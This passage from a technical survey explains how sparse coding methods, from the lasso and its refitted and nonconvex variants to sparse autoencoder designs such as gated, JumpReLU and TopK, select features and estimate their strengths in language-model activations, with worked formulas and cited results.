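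The linear model may fail when a layer has too few dimensions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies classifiers whose correct labels depend on sparse underlying variables through a linear compression. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the compression and is trained to the optimum, the part of its representation that affects the output loses the same information as the compression. So if the compression matrix has spark above $2k$, the matrix that maps the variables to this part of the representation does too, and the sparse variables remain uniquely recoverable. The paper proves that with fewer dimensions, the best representation is in general a nonlinear function of the variables, so $y=Dh$ no longer describes it.

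Finally, the dictionary has to be learned. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that if the true dictionary is well behaved and the data contain a sufficiently rich set of feature combinations, any different dictionary that is efficient in its number of atoms and in the number it uses per input must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms as the true one to describe an input. This result does not establish that training finds the true dictionary, and small errors in the learned atoms matter. If a learned atom has a cosine of 0.95 to the true direction, even the best possible coefficient leaves a remainder 31% as long as the feature's contribution. This remainder grows with the strength of the feature, and other atoms can become active to represent it.

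## When are the estimated strengths correct?

An estimate can have exactly the right support but the wrong value for every amplitude. This usually happens with the lasso, because its penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps as well as setting others to zero. Noise adds a second error, which grows when active atoms overlap, and any feature missing from the support distorts the estimated amplitudes of the included features. All three effects occur even when the dictionary is known, and each has a simple formula.

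### Soft thresholding

Shrinkage is easiest to see when the atoms are perpendicular to each other, so that there is no superposition. Let $z_i=\langle d_i,y\rangle$ be the projection of the activation onto atom $i$. With perpendicular unit atoms, the squared-error term of the lasso loss equals a constant plus $\tfrac12\sum_i(z_i-h_i)^2$, so each coefficient can be found separately by minimising

$$\tfrac12(z-h)^2+\lambda|h| .$$

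For positive $h$ the derivative is $h-z+\lambda$, which is zero at $h=z-\lambda$. That solution is positive only if $z>\lambda$. Negative coefficients behave in the same way with the signs reversed, and if $z$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ the minimum is at zero. Altogether,

$$\hat h=\mathrm{sign}(z)\,\max(|z|-\lambda,\,0) .$$

This rule, called soft thresholding, reduces every amplitude above $\lambda$ by $\lambda$ and sets the rest to zero. If the loss lacks the factor ½, as in the SAE loss given earlier, the threshold and the reduction are both $\lambda/2$.

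*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) compares the lasso with ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients. Ridge multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, whereas the lasso subtracts the same amount from each, which changes the ratios between strengths. With $\lambda=1$, features of strength 10 and 2 become 9 and 1, so their ratio rises from five to nine. Multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor cannot correct this, but adding $\lambda$ back to every nonzero coefficient does when the atoms are perpendicular.

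Subtracting a constant from each coefficient removes a larger share of a signal when the signal consists of many weak parts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed an activation with two components: a fixed cue along one atom, such as the presence of the word "wait", and a variable component spread randomly over $k-1$ other atoms. They assumed a perfect dictionary of perpendicular atoms, so any loss comes from the penalty. Suppose both components have an average squared length of 1, the second is spread over 100 atoms, and the penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.2. The cue keeps 80% of its amplitude. Each part of the second component has a typical size of only 0.1, and their theorem shows that at most 5.4% of that component's squared length survives. The actual share is about 1.2%. Their model leaves out SAE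 training, and they offer it as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of what SAEs learn.

### The two parts of the error

When atoms overlap, the coefficients no longer separate. The conditions for the lasso to find the correct support and signs gave a formula for its coefficients, which can be rearranged to show the error:

$$\hat h_S-h_S=(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\big(D_S^\top\varepsilon-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(h_S)\big) .$$

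The first part is noise, which doesn't contain $\lambda$ and averages to zero if $\varepsilon$ does. The second part is shrinkage, which is the same whenever the same features are active with the same signs.

The penalty that keeps false atoms out shrinks the estimated amplitudes by much more than the noise. For 65,536 nearly perpendicular atoms, this penalty was about $4.7\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one direction. A strong feature's amplitude then has an expected squared error of about $23\sigma^2$, of which $22\sigma^2$ comes from shrinkage.

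When atoms overlap, shrinkage depends on which features are active together. If two active atoms have cosine $\rho$, each coefficient shrinks toward zero by $\lambda/(1+\rho)$ when both are positive and by $\lambda/(1-\rho)$ when they have opposite signs. At $\rho=0.9$, the shrinkage is $0.53\lambda$ in the first case and $10\lambda$ in the second.

Some amplitudes can even rise. Recall the three atoms of the earlier example, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular and $d_3$ has cosine 0.6 with each. If all three features have strength 1, the lasso returns about

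$$(1-1.43\lambda,\;1-1.43\lambda,\;1+0.71\lambda)$$

for small $\lambda$. Increasing the third coefficient lets the other two fall, which lowers the total penalty. Adding a constant to every coefficient would now correct two amplitudes and make the third worse.

### Refitting

A refit takes the support from the lasso and recomputes the amplitudes by ordinary least squares on those atoms alone. If the support is right, the result is

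$$\hat h^{\text{refit}}_S=(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top y=h_S+(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top\varepsilon .$$

This estimate removes the shrinkage without changing the noise. It is also what least squares would give someone who knew the support from the start, which statisticians call the oracle estimate.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) refit the code of every activation while learning a dictionary, because shrunken coefficients would underestimate what the selected atoms contribute. The refit adjusts only the selected atoms' coefficients and keeps them non-negative, so it can reduce one to zero but cannot activate a new atom.

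The correction itself doesn't depend on whether the support is right. Lederer (2013), in *Trust, but verify*, derived the exact difference between a lasso estimate and its refit. In the notation used here, it is

$$\lambda\,(D_{\hat S}^\top D_{\hat S})^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat h_{\hat S}) ,$$

where $\hat S$ is whatever support the lasso chose. On the correct support this exactly cancels the shrinkage, but on a wrong one it can increase the error. In the three-atom example, with a true code of (1, 1, 0) and $\lambda=1$, the lasso selects only the third atom, whose feature is absent, and gives it a coefficient of 0.2. The refit raises that coefficient to 1.2, and the L2 error of the code goes from 1.43 to 1.85.

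Extra atoms do less damage than missing ones when there is little noise. At $\lambda=0.01$ the lasso selects all three atoms in that example, and a refit without noise returns exactly (1, 1, 0), with zero for the spurious atom. With noise, however, the lasso typically selects a spurious atom because the noise happens to point in its direction. If the atom's reading is $4.8\sigma$ and the penalty is $4.7\sigma$, soft thresholding leaves a harmless coefficient of $0.1\sigma$, but a refit restores it to $4.8\sigma$.

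Results from regression are consistent with this. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010) proved in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* that, as data accumulate, prediction error falls at least as fast with refitting as with the lasso alone. This holds even when the lasso misses some relevant variables, because those it misses have relatively small coefficients. In their simulations, with 100 observations of 500 variables, five of them relevant, refitting clearly beat the lasso at intermediate signal strengths and made little difference at very low ones.

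Lederer simulated harder cases. With two relevant variables, refitting more than halved the lasso's average prediction error, from 0.023 to 0.011, even though the variables were highly correlated. With 20 relevant variables out of 1,000 and pairwise correlations of about 0.99, refitting increased the error from 0.051 to 0.057. The refitted coefficients had an average L2 error of 3.51, worse than the 2.68 from setting every coefficient to zero. Correlations that high would be extreme for a whole dictionary, but a few nearly parallel atoms could cause the same problem locally.

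### Missed atoms

Suppose that two features have strengths 1 and 0.5, that their atoms have cosine 0.4, and that a method selects only the first. Least squares then projects the activation onto the first atom and gets

$$1+0.4\times0.5=1.2 .$$

The estimate includes the part of the second feature that points along the first atom. In general, if $M$ is the set of missed atoms and the selected atoms are all truly active, a refit has the bias

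$$(D_{\hat S}^\top D_{\hat S})^{-1}D_{\hat S}^\top D_M h_M .$$

A support error has thus caused an amplitude error in a feature that the method correctly detected. The size of the error also varies with the input. The method estimates the first feature's strength as 1.2 when the second feature is present and 1 when it is absent, so someone comparing the two estimates would wrongly conclude that the first feature had become stronger.

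Matching pursuit can produce a similar error even when it selects both atoms. The projections are 1.2 and 0.9, so it selects the first atom and gives it a coefficient of 1.2. The residual is $-0.2d_1+0.5d_2$, whose projection onto the second atom is $0.5-0.08=0.42$. If the method stops there, the support is right, but the first amplitude is too high and the second too low. If it continues, it lowers the first coefficient to 1.03, then raises the second to 0.49, and further steps converge to the true values. A joint refit, which orthogonal matching pursuit does after every selection, gives the true values in one step.

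| Method | First amplitude | Second amplitude | L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the first atom alone | 1.2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Lasso with λ = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Joint refit on both atoms | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Tibshirani saw the same two tendencies in real data from a study relating eight clinical measures to the level of a protein in the blood of men with prostate cancer. The lasso chose the same three measures as best-subset selection, which fits every group of variables by least squares. Compared with the coefficients from a regression on all eight measures, those from subset selection tended to be larger and those from the lasso were smaller. Tibshirani noted that subset selection commonly inflates coefficients in this way when the variables are positively correlated.

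Features that are negligible individually can matter together. If a method misses 20 features of strength 0.1, and each of their atoms has cosine 0.1 with the same selected atom, they raise that atom's estimated amplitude by 0.2. If the cosines had random signs, the contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.04.

### Overlapping atoms

With the support right and the shrinkage removed, noise is the only error left. If its entries are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the covariance matrix of the refitted amplitudes is $\sigma^2(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}$. For two atoms with cosine $\rho$,

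$$(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\rho\\-\rho&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the overlap multiplies the variance of each amplitude by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The factor is only 1.2 at $\rho=0.4$, but at $\rho=0.9$ it is about 5.3, which makes the typical error 2.3 times as large.

The negative entries mean that the two errors tend to have opposite signs. At $\rho=0.9$, the sum of the amplitudes has a variance of $1.05\sigma^2$, while their difference has a variance of $20\sigma^2$. The activation therefore determines the combined strength of two similar features quite well, but only weakly determines how that strength is divided between them. The sum may be enough for someone who wants to know how much of either is present.

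With more than two active atoms, the factor becomes $1/(1-R_i^2)$, where $R_i^2$ is the share of atom $i$'s squared length that the other active atoms can reproduce. For 100 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, this share is about 2.4%, and the variance rises by about as much. Large amplitude errors of this kind come from groups of similar atoms that are active together, and counting the active atoms would not reveal these groups.

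### Small L2 error without the right support

So far the amplitudes have been easy to discuss only on a correct support. An L2 guarantee is different: it bounds the total error of the code and leaves the support unspecified. A short argument shows why such a guarantee needs no minimum amplitude. Suppose that the true code $h$ and an estimate $\hat h$ each have at most $k$ active atoms and reproduce the activation to within a distance $\tau$. Then $D\hat h$ and $Dh$ are at most $2\tau$ apart, and the restricted isometry property gives

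$$\|\hat h-h\|_2\le\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}} .$$

The error bound does not depend on the individual features' strengths. Missing a feature that is too weak to find adds at most that feature's strength to the error.

*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* proves a bound of the same form for L1 minimisation, whose solution can have more than $k$ active atoms. It also proves that no method can do fundamentally better if the noise can be any vector of length $\tau$. According to *Topics in Compressed Sensing* (2009), the original condition concerned $3k$ atoms, and Candès later replaced it with the condition on $\delta_{2k}$ given earlier.

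This worst-case bound is loose for random noise. In 4,096 dimensions the noise vector has a length of about $64\sigma$, so with $\delta_{2k}=0.4$ the bound is about $165\sigma$. If 100 nearly perpendicular atoms are active and the support is known, each amplitude has an error of about $\sigma$, so the L2 error is about $10\sigma$. The lasso with a penalty of $4.7\sigma$ has an error of about $48\sigma$ when all the amplitudes are large. Belloni and Chernozhukov describe the same gap in regression, where the lasso's error is about $\sqrt{\log N}$ times that of an oracle that knows the support.

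An estimated code can have a small L2 error even when its support is very inaccurate. Suppose a code has one amplitude of 10 and nine of 0.3, and the estimate contains only the first. The L2 error is 0.9, or 9% of the length of the code, but the estimate misses nine of the ten active features. *Sparse Vector Distributions and Recovery from Compressed Sensing* (2011) analyses cases like this, in which an algorithm finds only the largest element and still meets an L2 criterion for successful recovery. It also found that the measured performance of five algorithms depended on the criterion used.

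An L2 bound on the error implies the right support when the active features are strong enough. Suppose the error is at most $\eta$ and one selects the support by keeping the $k$ largest coefficients. *Sobolev Duals for Random Frames and Sigma-Delta Quantization of Compressed Sensing Measurements* (2010) points out that this selection can fail if a true amplitude is below $\eta$, because its estimate may be zero. The selection always recovers the right support if every true amplitude exceeds $2\eta$, because each active atom then has an estimated coefficient above $\eta$ and no inactive atom does.

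*Information theoretic bounds for Compressed Sensing* (2008) proves that exact support recovery requires the signal-to-noise ratio to grow at least like $\log N$, however many measurements one takes. For activations, this means that adding dimensions cannot make arbitrarily weak features detectable if the noise in each direction stays the same. One can still estimate the whole code to within a small L2 error, since weak features contribute little to that error.

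### Choosing the penalty

The two goals also call for different values of $\lambda$. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 4,096 perpendicular atoms, that 40 atoms are active with amplitudes far above the noise, and that coefficients may have either sign. Increasing $\lambda$ removes false atoms but shrinks all 40 true amplitudes further. A false atom just above the threshold has a coefficient close to zero, so it adds very little squared error. The value of $\lambda$ that minimises the expected squared error therefore leaves many false atoms in the decomposition.

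| Penalty | False atoms | Squared L2 error, lasso | Squared L2 error, after a refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95σ (smallest lasso error) | 208 | 246σ² | 1,190σ² |
| 4.08σ (few false atoms) | 0.2 | 705σ² | 43σ² |

At the first penalty, the lasso has its smallest error, but only 16% of the atoms it selects are truly active. At the second penalty, the support is almost always right, but the error is nearly three times as large. Because the atoms are perpendicular, the error in the code equals the error in predicting the noiseless activation, so a researcher who tuned the penalty for prediction would choose the first penalty.

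With refitting, the larger penalty gives the smaller error. Refitting reduces its error to $43\sigma^2$, close to the $40\sigma^2$ achievable when the support is known. After the smaller penalty, refitting multiplies the error by almost five, because it restores the full reading of at least $1.95\sigma$ on each of the 208 false atoms. The best procedure here is therefore to select atoms with a large penalty and then estimate their amplitudes without one. This would work less well if some of the 40 amplitudes were near $4\sigma$.

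*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* established this conflict in an equally simple setting. All the variables are independent except for one correlated pair, and the task is to select the variables that help predict one member of the pair. The only correct choice is the other member, but as the number of variables grows, the penalty that gives the best predictions also selects many pure-noise variables. Even if the number of variables stays fixed, the chance of selecting them does not go to zero.

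*The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) proved a related result for the coefficients themselves. If the penalty is small enough for the lasso to estimate them at the best possible rate, the probability of selecting the wrong variables does not go to zero. Accepting a slower rate does not always solve the problem, because the irrepresentable condition may fail. *Relaxed Lasso* (2007) found that the lasso selects many noise variables when cross-validation chooses the penalty by predictive accuracy on held-out data.

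### Less shrinkage for strong features

Several methods are designed to produce both a reliable support and accurate amplitudes in a single procedure. *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (Fan and Li, 2001) proposes that an estimator should set small coefficients exactly to zero, keep large ones nearly unbiased, and change continuously with the data. Soft thresholding biases large coefficients. Hard thresholding, which keeps every reading above $\lambda$ unchanged, is discontinuous, since a tiny change in the data can make a coefficient jump from zero to $\lambda$. With perpendicular atoms, the lasso followed by a refit is exactly hard thresholding.

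Fan and Li's own penalty, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), has all three. It rises like the L1 penalty for small coefficients and levels off for large ones, so a strong feature costs no more than a moderately strong one. For perpendicular atoms and a positive reading $z$, the estimate is

$$\hat h=\begin{cases}\max(z-\lambda,0)& z\le2\lambda\\[2pt]\dfrac{(a-1)z-a\lambda}{a-2}&2\lambda<z\le a\lambda\\[6pt]z&z>a\lambda\end{cases}$$

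where they recommend $a=3.7$. The minimax concave penalty follows the same idea. Its motivation, in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (2010), is that the lasso's bias can itself prevent correct selection.

Penalties that level off are not convex, which makes the optimisation harder. An algorithm can stop at a local minimum that is not the best one. *One-Step Sparse Estimates in Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood Models* (Zou and Li, 2008) addresses this by replacing the penalty with a linear approximation.

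The adaptive lasso stays convex and uses a preliminary estimate $\tilde h$ to give each coefficient its own penalty, $\lambda/|\tilde h_i|^\gamma$, so atoms with larger preliminary coefficients are penalised less. Zou proved that with a suitable $\lambda$ it selects the right variables with probability tending to one and estimates their coefficients as well as if the support had been known. The preliminary estimate usually comes from ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when there are more atoms than dimensions. Activations in superposition would therefore need a different preliminary estimate, such as an ordinary lasso code, and any atom which that estimate set to zero would stay at zero.

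The relaxed lasso separates selection from estimation and uses a different amount of penalty for each. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise, or Lasso?*, study a simple version that mixes the lasso estimate with its refit:

$$\hat h^{\text{relax}}=\gamma\,\hat h^{\text{lasso}}+(1-\gamma)\,\hat h^{\text{refit}},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1 .$$

For the selected atoms, this only multiplies the shrinkage by $\gamma$. The table below compares the estimates for perpendicular atoms with $\lambda=1$.

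| Reading | Lasso | Lasso and refit | SCAD | Adaptive lasso (γ = 1) | Relaxed lasso (γ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.59 | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Shrinkage also limits the damage from false atoms, so removing all of it is not always best. Hastie and colleagues compared the lasso with best-subset selection, which applies no shrinkage, on problems with 70 observations and 30 variables. The lasso was more accurate when the signal had 0.7 times the variance of the noise and the variables were moderately correlated, while best-subset selection was more accurate when the signal had twice the variance of the noise and the variables were uncorrelated. Across their wider simulations, the relaxed lasso did best overall, roughly matching the lasso when the noise was high and best-subset selection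 when it was low. These comparisons concern prediction. Hastie and colleagues also argue that high signal-to-noise ratios are rare in ordinary observational data, but that argument does not apply to network activations, where the "noise" is whatever the dictionary omits.

### Amplitudes near the threshold

The theorems for SCAD and the adaptive lasso hold each true coefficient fixed while the sample grows, so every nonzero coefficient eventually becomes large relative to the noise. In that limit, one can select the features from the data and then estimate their strengths as if the support had been given. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, call this apparent guarantee "too good to be true". At any actual sample size, some nonzero coefficients could still be too small relative to the noise for the result to apply.

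Their title refers to an old example by Hodges. His estimate of a mean from $n$ observations with variance 1 is the sample average if its absolute value is larger than $n^{-1/4}$, and zero otherwise. As $n$ grows, this gives exactly zero when the true mean is zero and behaves like the sample average when it is not. With 10,000 observations, the sample average has a standard error of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1. If the true mean is 0.05, five standard errors from zero, Hodges' estimate is almost always zero. Its squared error is then 25 times that of the sample average, and this factor grows with the sample size.

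Leeb and Pötscher proved that the problem affects any estimator that sets truly zero coefficients to zero with probability tending to one. If one coefficient has a true value of $s/\sqrt n$, the data look so similar to data with a zero coefficient that the estimator still returns zero for it with probability tending to one. Its squared error, scaled by $n$, is then about $s^2$. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case scaled error grows without limit, whereas for least squares it stays bounded. Leeb and Pötscher and *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) both point out that one such coefficient is enough to cause this, whatever the values of the others.

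Leeb and Pötscher also repeated a simulation that Fan and Li had used to support SCAD. The original used eight variables and a single set of true coefficients, (3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), in which every value is either zero or large. When they changed these coefficients slightly, SCAD did worse than least squares at some of the new values. When they tuned SCAD to find the zeros reliably, its worst-case performance relative to least squares declined as the sample grew.

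The difficulty also arises for a single activation. Suppose that the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the threshold is $4.7\sigma$, and a feature has a true strength of $4\sigma$. The lasso followed by a refit misses the feature about 76% of the time. Otherwise, its estimate is above $4.7\sigma$, and $5.3\sigma$ on average, because the feature passes the threshold only when the noise adds enough to its strength. The estimate is therefore always either zero or too high. The expected squared error is about $12.6\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for least squares with the support known. A plain lasso misses the feature in the same cases, but its estimate averages only $0.6\sigma$ when it detects the feature.

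Standard error bars do not account for this, because they are calculated as if the support had been fixed in advance. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) shows that an interval built around a sparse estimate must be wide to contain the true value with a guaranteed probability.

This objection matters most for features whose strength varies continuously down to zero, since some of their occurrences will always lie near the threshold. It matters much less for a feature that is either absent or strong. In that case, a refit can give accurate amplitudes if the support includes every active atom that overlaps with the feature.

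## How do sparse autoencoders select features and set their strengths?

A refit corrects the amplitudes by solving a new least-squares problem for every activation. An SAE has only its encoder, which must produce the support and the amplitudes in a single pass. Each of the designs below starts from one number per atom, the pre-activation

$$\pi_i=w_i^\top(y-b)+c_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W$ and $c_i$ is the atom's bias. The designs differ in how they turn these numbers into a code and in what they penalise during training.

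### ReLU with an L1 penalty

In the original design, $\hat h_i=\max(\pi_i,0)$. The weights $w_i$ and the bias $c_i$ set both the support and the amplitude, so the L1 penalty that keeps the code sparse also shrinks the amplitudes.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured the result in Pythia-70m, a small language model. They trained an SAE with 2,048 atoms on each of six layers. In five of the layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the activations.

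Part of that shortfall would exist without any penalty. A reconstruction that misses 19% of the activation's squared length has only 90% of its length, even if its amplitudes are unbiased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the gated SAE paper, therefore used a different measure:

$$\gamma=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|\hat y\|_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\langle\hat y,y\rangle} .$$

$\gamma$ is the number that minimises the squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. It is 1 when there is no overall bias and below 1 when there is shrinkage.

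To correct the amplitudes, Wright and Sharkey gave each atom an adjustable scale factor and trained these factors without the penalty. They kept the encoder fixed, so the support could not change. The squared error fell by 6%. Replacing the activations with reconstructions raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and the scale factors removed 16% of that rise. Training the decoder as well raised these reductions to 9% and 24%. When they trained the encoder without the penalty, the number of active atoms rose sharply, because the encoder weights that caused the shrinkage had also kept the code sparse.

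A scale factor is an imperfect correction because the penalty subtracts roughly the same amount from every active coefficient. As this would predict, weakly active atoms needed larger factors (the correlation between an atom's factor and the logarithm of its average strength was −0.71). But frequently active atoms also needed larger factors, which the simple theory did not predict.

Wright and Sharkey also described an amplitude error that the penalty does not cause. Interference from other features adds noise to the encoder's estimate of a feature, and a regression on noisy inputs gives coefficients that are too small. This effect, called regression dilution, arises in the encoder, so adjusting the scale factors and the decoder cannot remove it.

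### The gated SAE

The gated SAE computes two numbers for each atom:

$$\pi_i^{\text{gate}}=w_i^\top(y-b)+c_i^{\text{gate}},\qquad \pi_i^{\text{mag}}=e^{r_i}\,w_i^\top(y-b)+c_i^{\text{mag}} .$$

The code combines them as

$$\hat h_i=\mathbf 1[\pi_i^{\text{gate}}>0]\;\max(\pi_i^{\text{mag}},0) .$$

The gate path determines whether the atom is active, and the magnitude path determines its amplitude. Both use the same direction $w_i$, so each atom needs only two extra parameters, a scale $r_i$ and a second bias. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the two paths entirely separate weights, the results were slightly worse.

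Because the paths share a direction, the gate opens exactly when $\pi_i^{\text{mag}}$ passes the value

$$\theta_i=c_i^{\text{mag}}-e^{r_i}c_i^{\text{gate}} .$$

If $\theta_i$ is positive, the encoder leaves readings above $\theta_i$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Suppose again that interference pushes the reading as high as 0.3 when the feature is absent. A threshold of 0.3 removes these false activations without subtracting anything from the true ones.

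The training loss has three terms:

$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\max(\pi_i^{\text{gate}},0)+\|y-\hat y^{\text{gate}}\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the error of the actual reconstruction. It cannot train the gate's bias, because the gate is a step function with zero derivative almost everywhere. The second term is the L1 penalty, which applies only to the gate and would close every gate on its own. To prevent this, the third term penalizes the error of an auxiliary reconstruction $\hat y^{\text{gate}}$, which uses the gate's positive pre-activations as the code. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the third term does not change the dictionary.

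The last two terms form the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE with a fixed dictionary. For a single feature of strength 1 and $\lambda=1$, an ordinary SAE returns ½. The gate's pre-activation also settles at ½, but the gated SAE uses this value only to decide whether the feature is active, so the magnitude path can still return 1. The gated SAE thus resembles a lasso followed by a refit, except that the magnitude path applies the same linear map regardless of which other atoms are active.

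The separation is also incomplete because the penalty still affects the shared direction $w_i$. The scale $r_i$ can compensate for a change in the length of $w_i$ but not for a change in its direction.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated SAEs with L1 SAEs on three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They gave the L1 SAEs 50% more atoms to equalise the training compute. Gated SAEs reconstructed the activations better at every level of sparsity, and typically needed half as many active atoms for the same quality. On the two models where the paper reports $\gamma$, it was close to 1 for gated SAEs, whereas for L1 SAEs it was below 1 and fell as $\lambda$ increased. Human raters who did not know which SAE an atom came from found atoms from the two kinds about equally interpretable.

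Better amplitudes explain only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement over the L1 SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained L1 SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and bias for the amplitudes. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the gated SAE. The L1 penalty had evidently caused the SAE to learn worse directions, which correcting the amplitudes could not fix.

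### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the separate gate and learned the threshold directly:

$$\hat h_i=\begin{cases}\pi_i&\pi_i>\theta_i\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \text{loss}=\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\|\hat h\|_0 .$$

Here $\|\hat h\|_0$, the L0 penalty, is the number of active atoms. A strong feature adds as much to the penalty as a weak one, so the penalty does not shrink amplitudes. It trains only the thresholds $\theta_i$. The other parameters are trained only on the reconstruction error, but $w_i$ and $c_i$ still affect the support because they determine which readings exceed the threshold.

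In the simple case of perpendicular atoms, keeping a coefficient of size $z$ lowers the squared error by $z^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the best threshold is $\sqrt\lambda$. Amplitudes above it stay the same. The change in penalty therefore replaces the L1 penalty's soft thresholding with the hard thresholding described in the previous section.

Training the threshold takes some care. Moving it slightly leaves the code of almost every input unchanged, so the loss on a single input has no useful derivative. The average loss over all inputs does have one, because some inputs have readings close to the threshold:

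$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\text{loss}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb E\big[2\theta_i\,d_i^\top(y-\hat y)\,\big|\,\pi_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i) .$$

The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the atom's readings at the threshold. The expectation is the average reduction in squared error from keeping the atom when its reading is exactly at the threshold. If that reduction is smaller than $\lambda$, gradient descent raises the threshold. In practice, training estimates the expression from inputs whose readings fall within a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

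At the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B better than gated SAEs did and at least as well as TopK SAEs, which are described below. They also had more atoms that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These atoms tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 atoms. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses the JumpReLU design with a separate threshold for each atom.

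A threshold removes the shrinkage, but a feature's selection and its estimated strength still depend on the same noisy reading. A true strength just below the threshold is therefore estimated as either zero or too high, as it was for the lasso with a refit.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE fixes the number of active atoms and trains on the reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero:

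$$\hat h=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(y-b)\big),\qquad \text{loss}=\|y-\hat y\|_2^2 .$$

Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced the method of keeping only the $k$ largest activations in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where they trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations. An atom that never ranks among the top $k$ receives no gradient and can stay inactive permanently, so they added an auxiliary loss that trains these "dead" atoms to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

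The number $k$ sets the size of the support, and the encoder weights determine which atoms are in it. Whether an atom is active depends on the other atoms' readings as well as its own. An atom with a reading of 2 may be active on one token but inactive on another where $k$ other atoms have higher readings.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the fixed count. During training, BatchTopK takes a batch of $n$ inputs together and keeps the $nk$ largest pre-activations among them, so the average is $k$ but individual inputs can have more or fewer. After training, the code for one input should not depend on the rest of a batch, so a single threshold replaces the ranking:

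$$\hat h_i=\pi_i\,\mathbf 1[\pi_i>\theta] .$$

Here $\theta$ is the smallest reading kept in a training batch, averaged over many batches. In one trained SAE, some inputs activated a single atom and others more than 80. The single-atom inputs were mostly the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses batch selection in training and a fixed threshold afterwards.

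*Priors in Time* (2025) relates TopK and BatchTopK to a penalised loss. TopK behaves as if each input had its own penalty weight, adjusted until exactly $k$ atoms remain, while BatchTopK behaves as if the whole batch shared one weight.

| Design | When atom $i$ is active | Amplitude | What sets the number of active atoms | Penalty on amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and L1 | $\pi_i>0$ | $\pi_i$ | $\lambda$ | Yes |
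| Gated | $\pi_i^{\text{gate}}>0$ | $\pi_i^{\text{mag}}$ | $\lambda$, through the gate | Only through the shared direction |
| JumpReLU | $\pi_i>\theta_i$ | $\pi_i$ | $\lambda$, through the thresholds | No |
| TopK | $\pi_i$ is among the input's $k$ largest | $\pi_i$ | $k$, for every input | No |
| BatchTopK, after training | $\pi_i>\theta$ | $\pi_i$ | $k$, on average | No |

### Re-optimising the amplitudes on a fixed support

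Gao and colleagues devised a test of the amplitudes alone. They ran an SAE, recorded which atoms were active on each input (the support), and then adjusted only those atoms' coefficients to minimise the reconstruction error, keeping the dictionary fixed and the coefficients non-negative.

Refitting increased the amplitudes on average for ReLU SAEs, as expected if the L1 penalty had shrunk them. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and showed no consistent direction. Refitting noticeably improved reconstruction for both types but closed only part of the gap between them, so the rest must come from the support or the dictionary.

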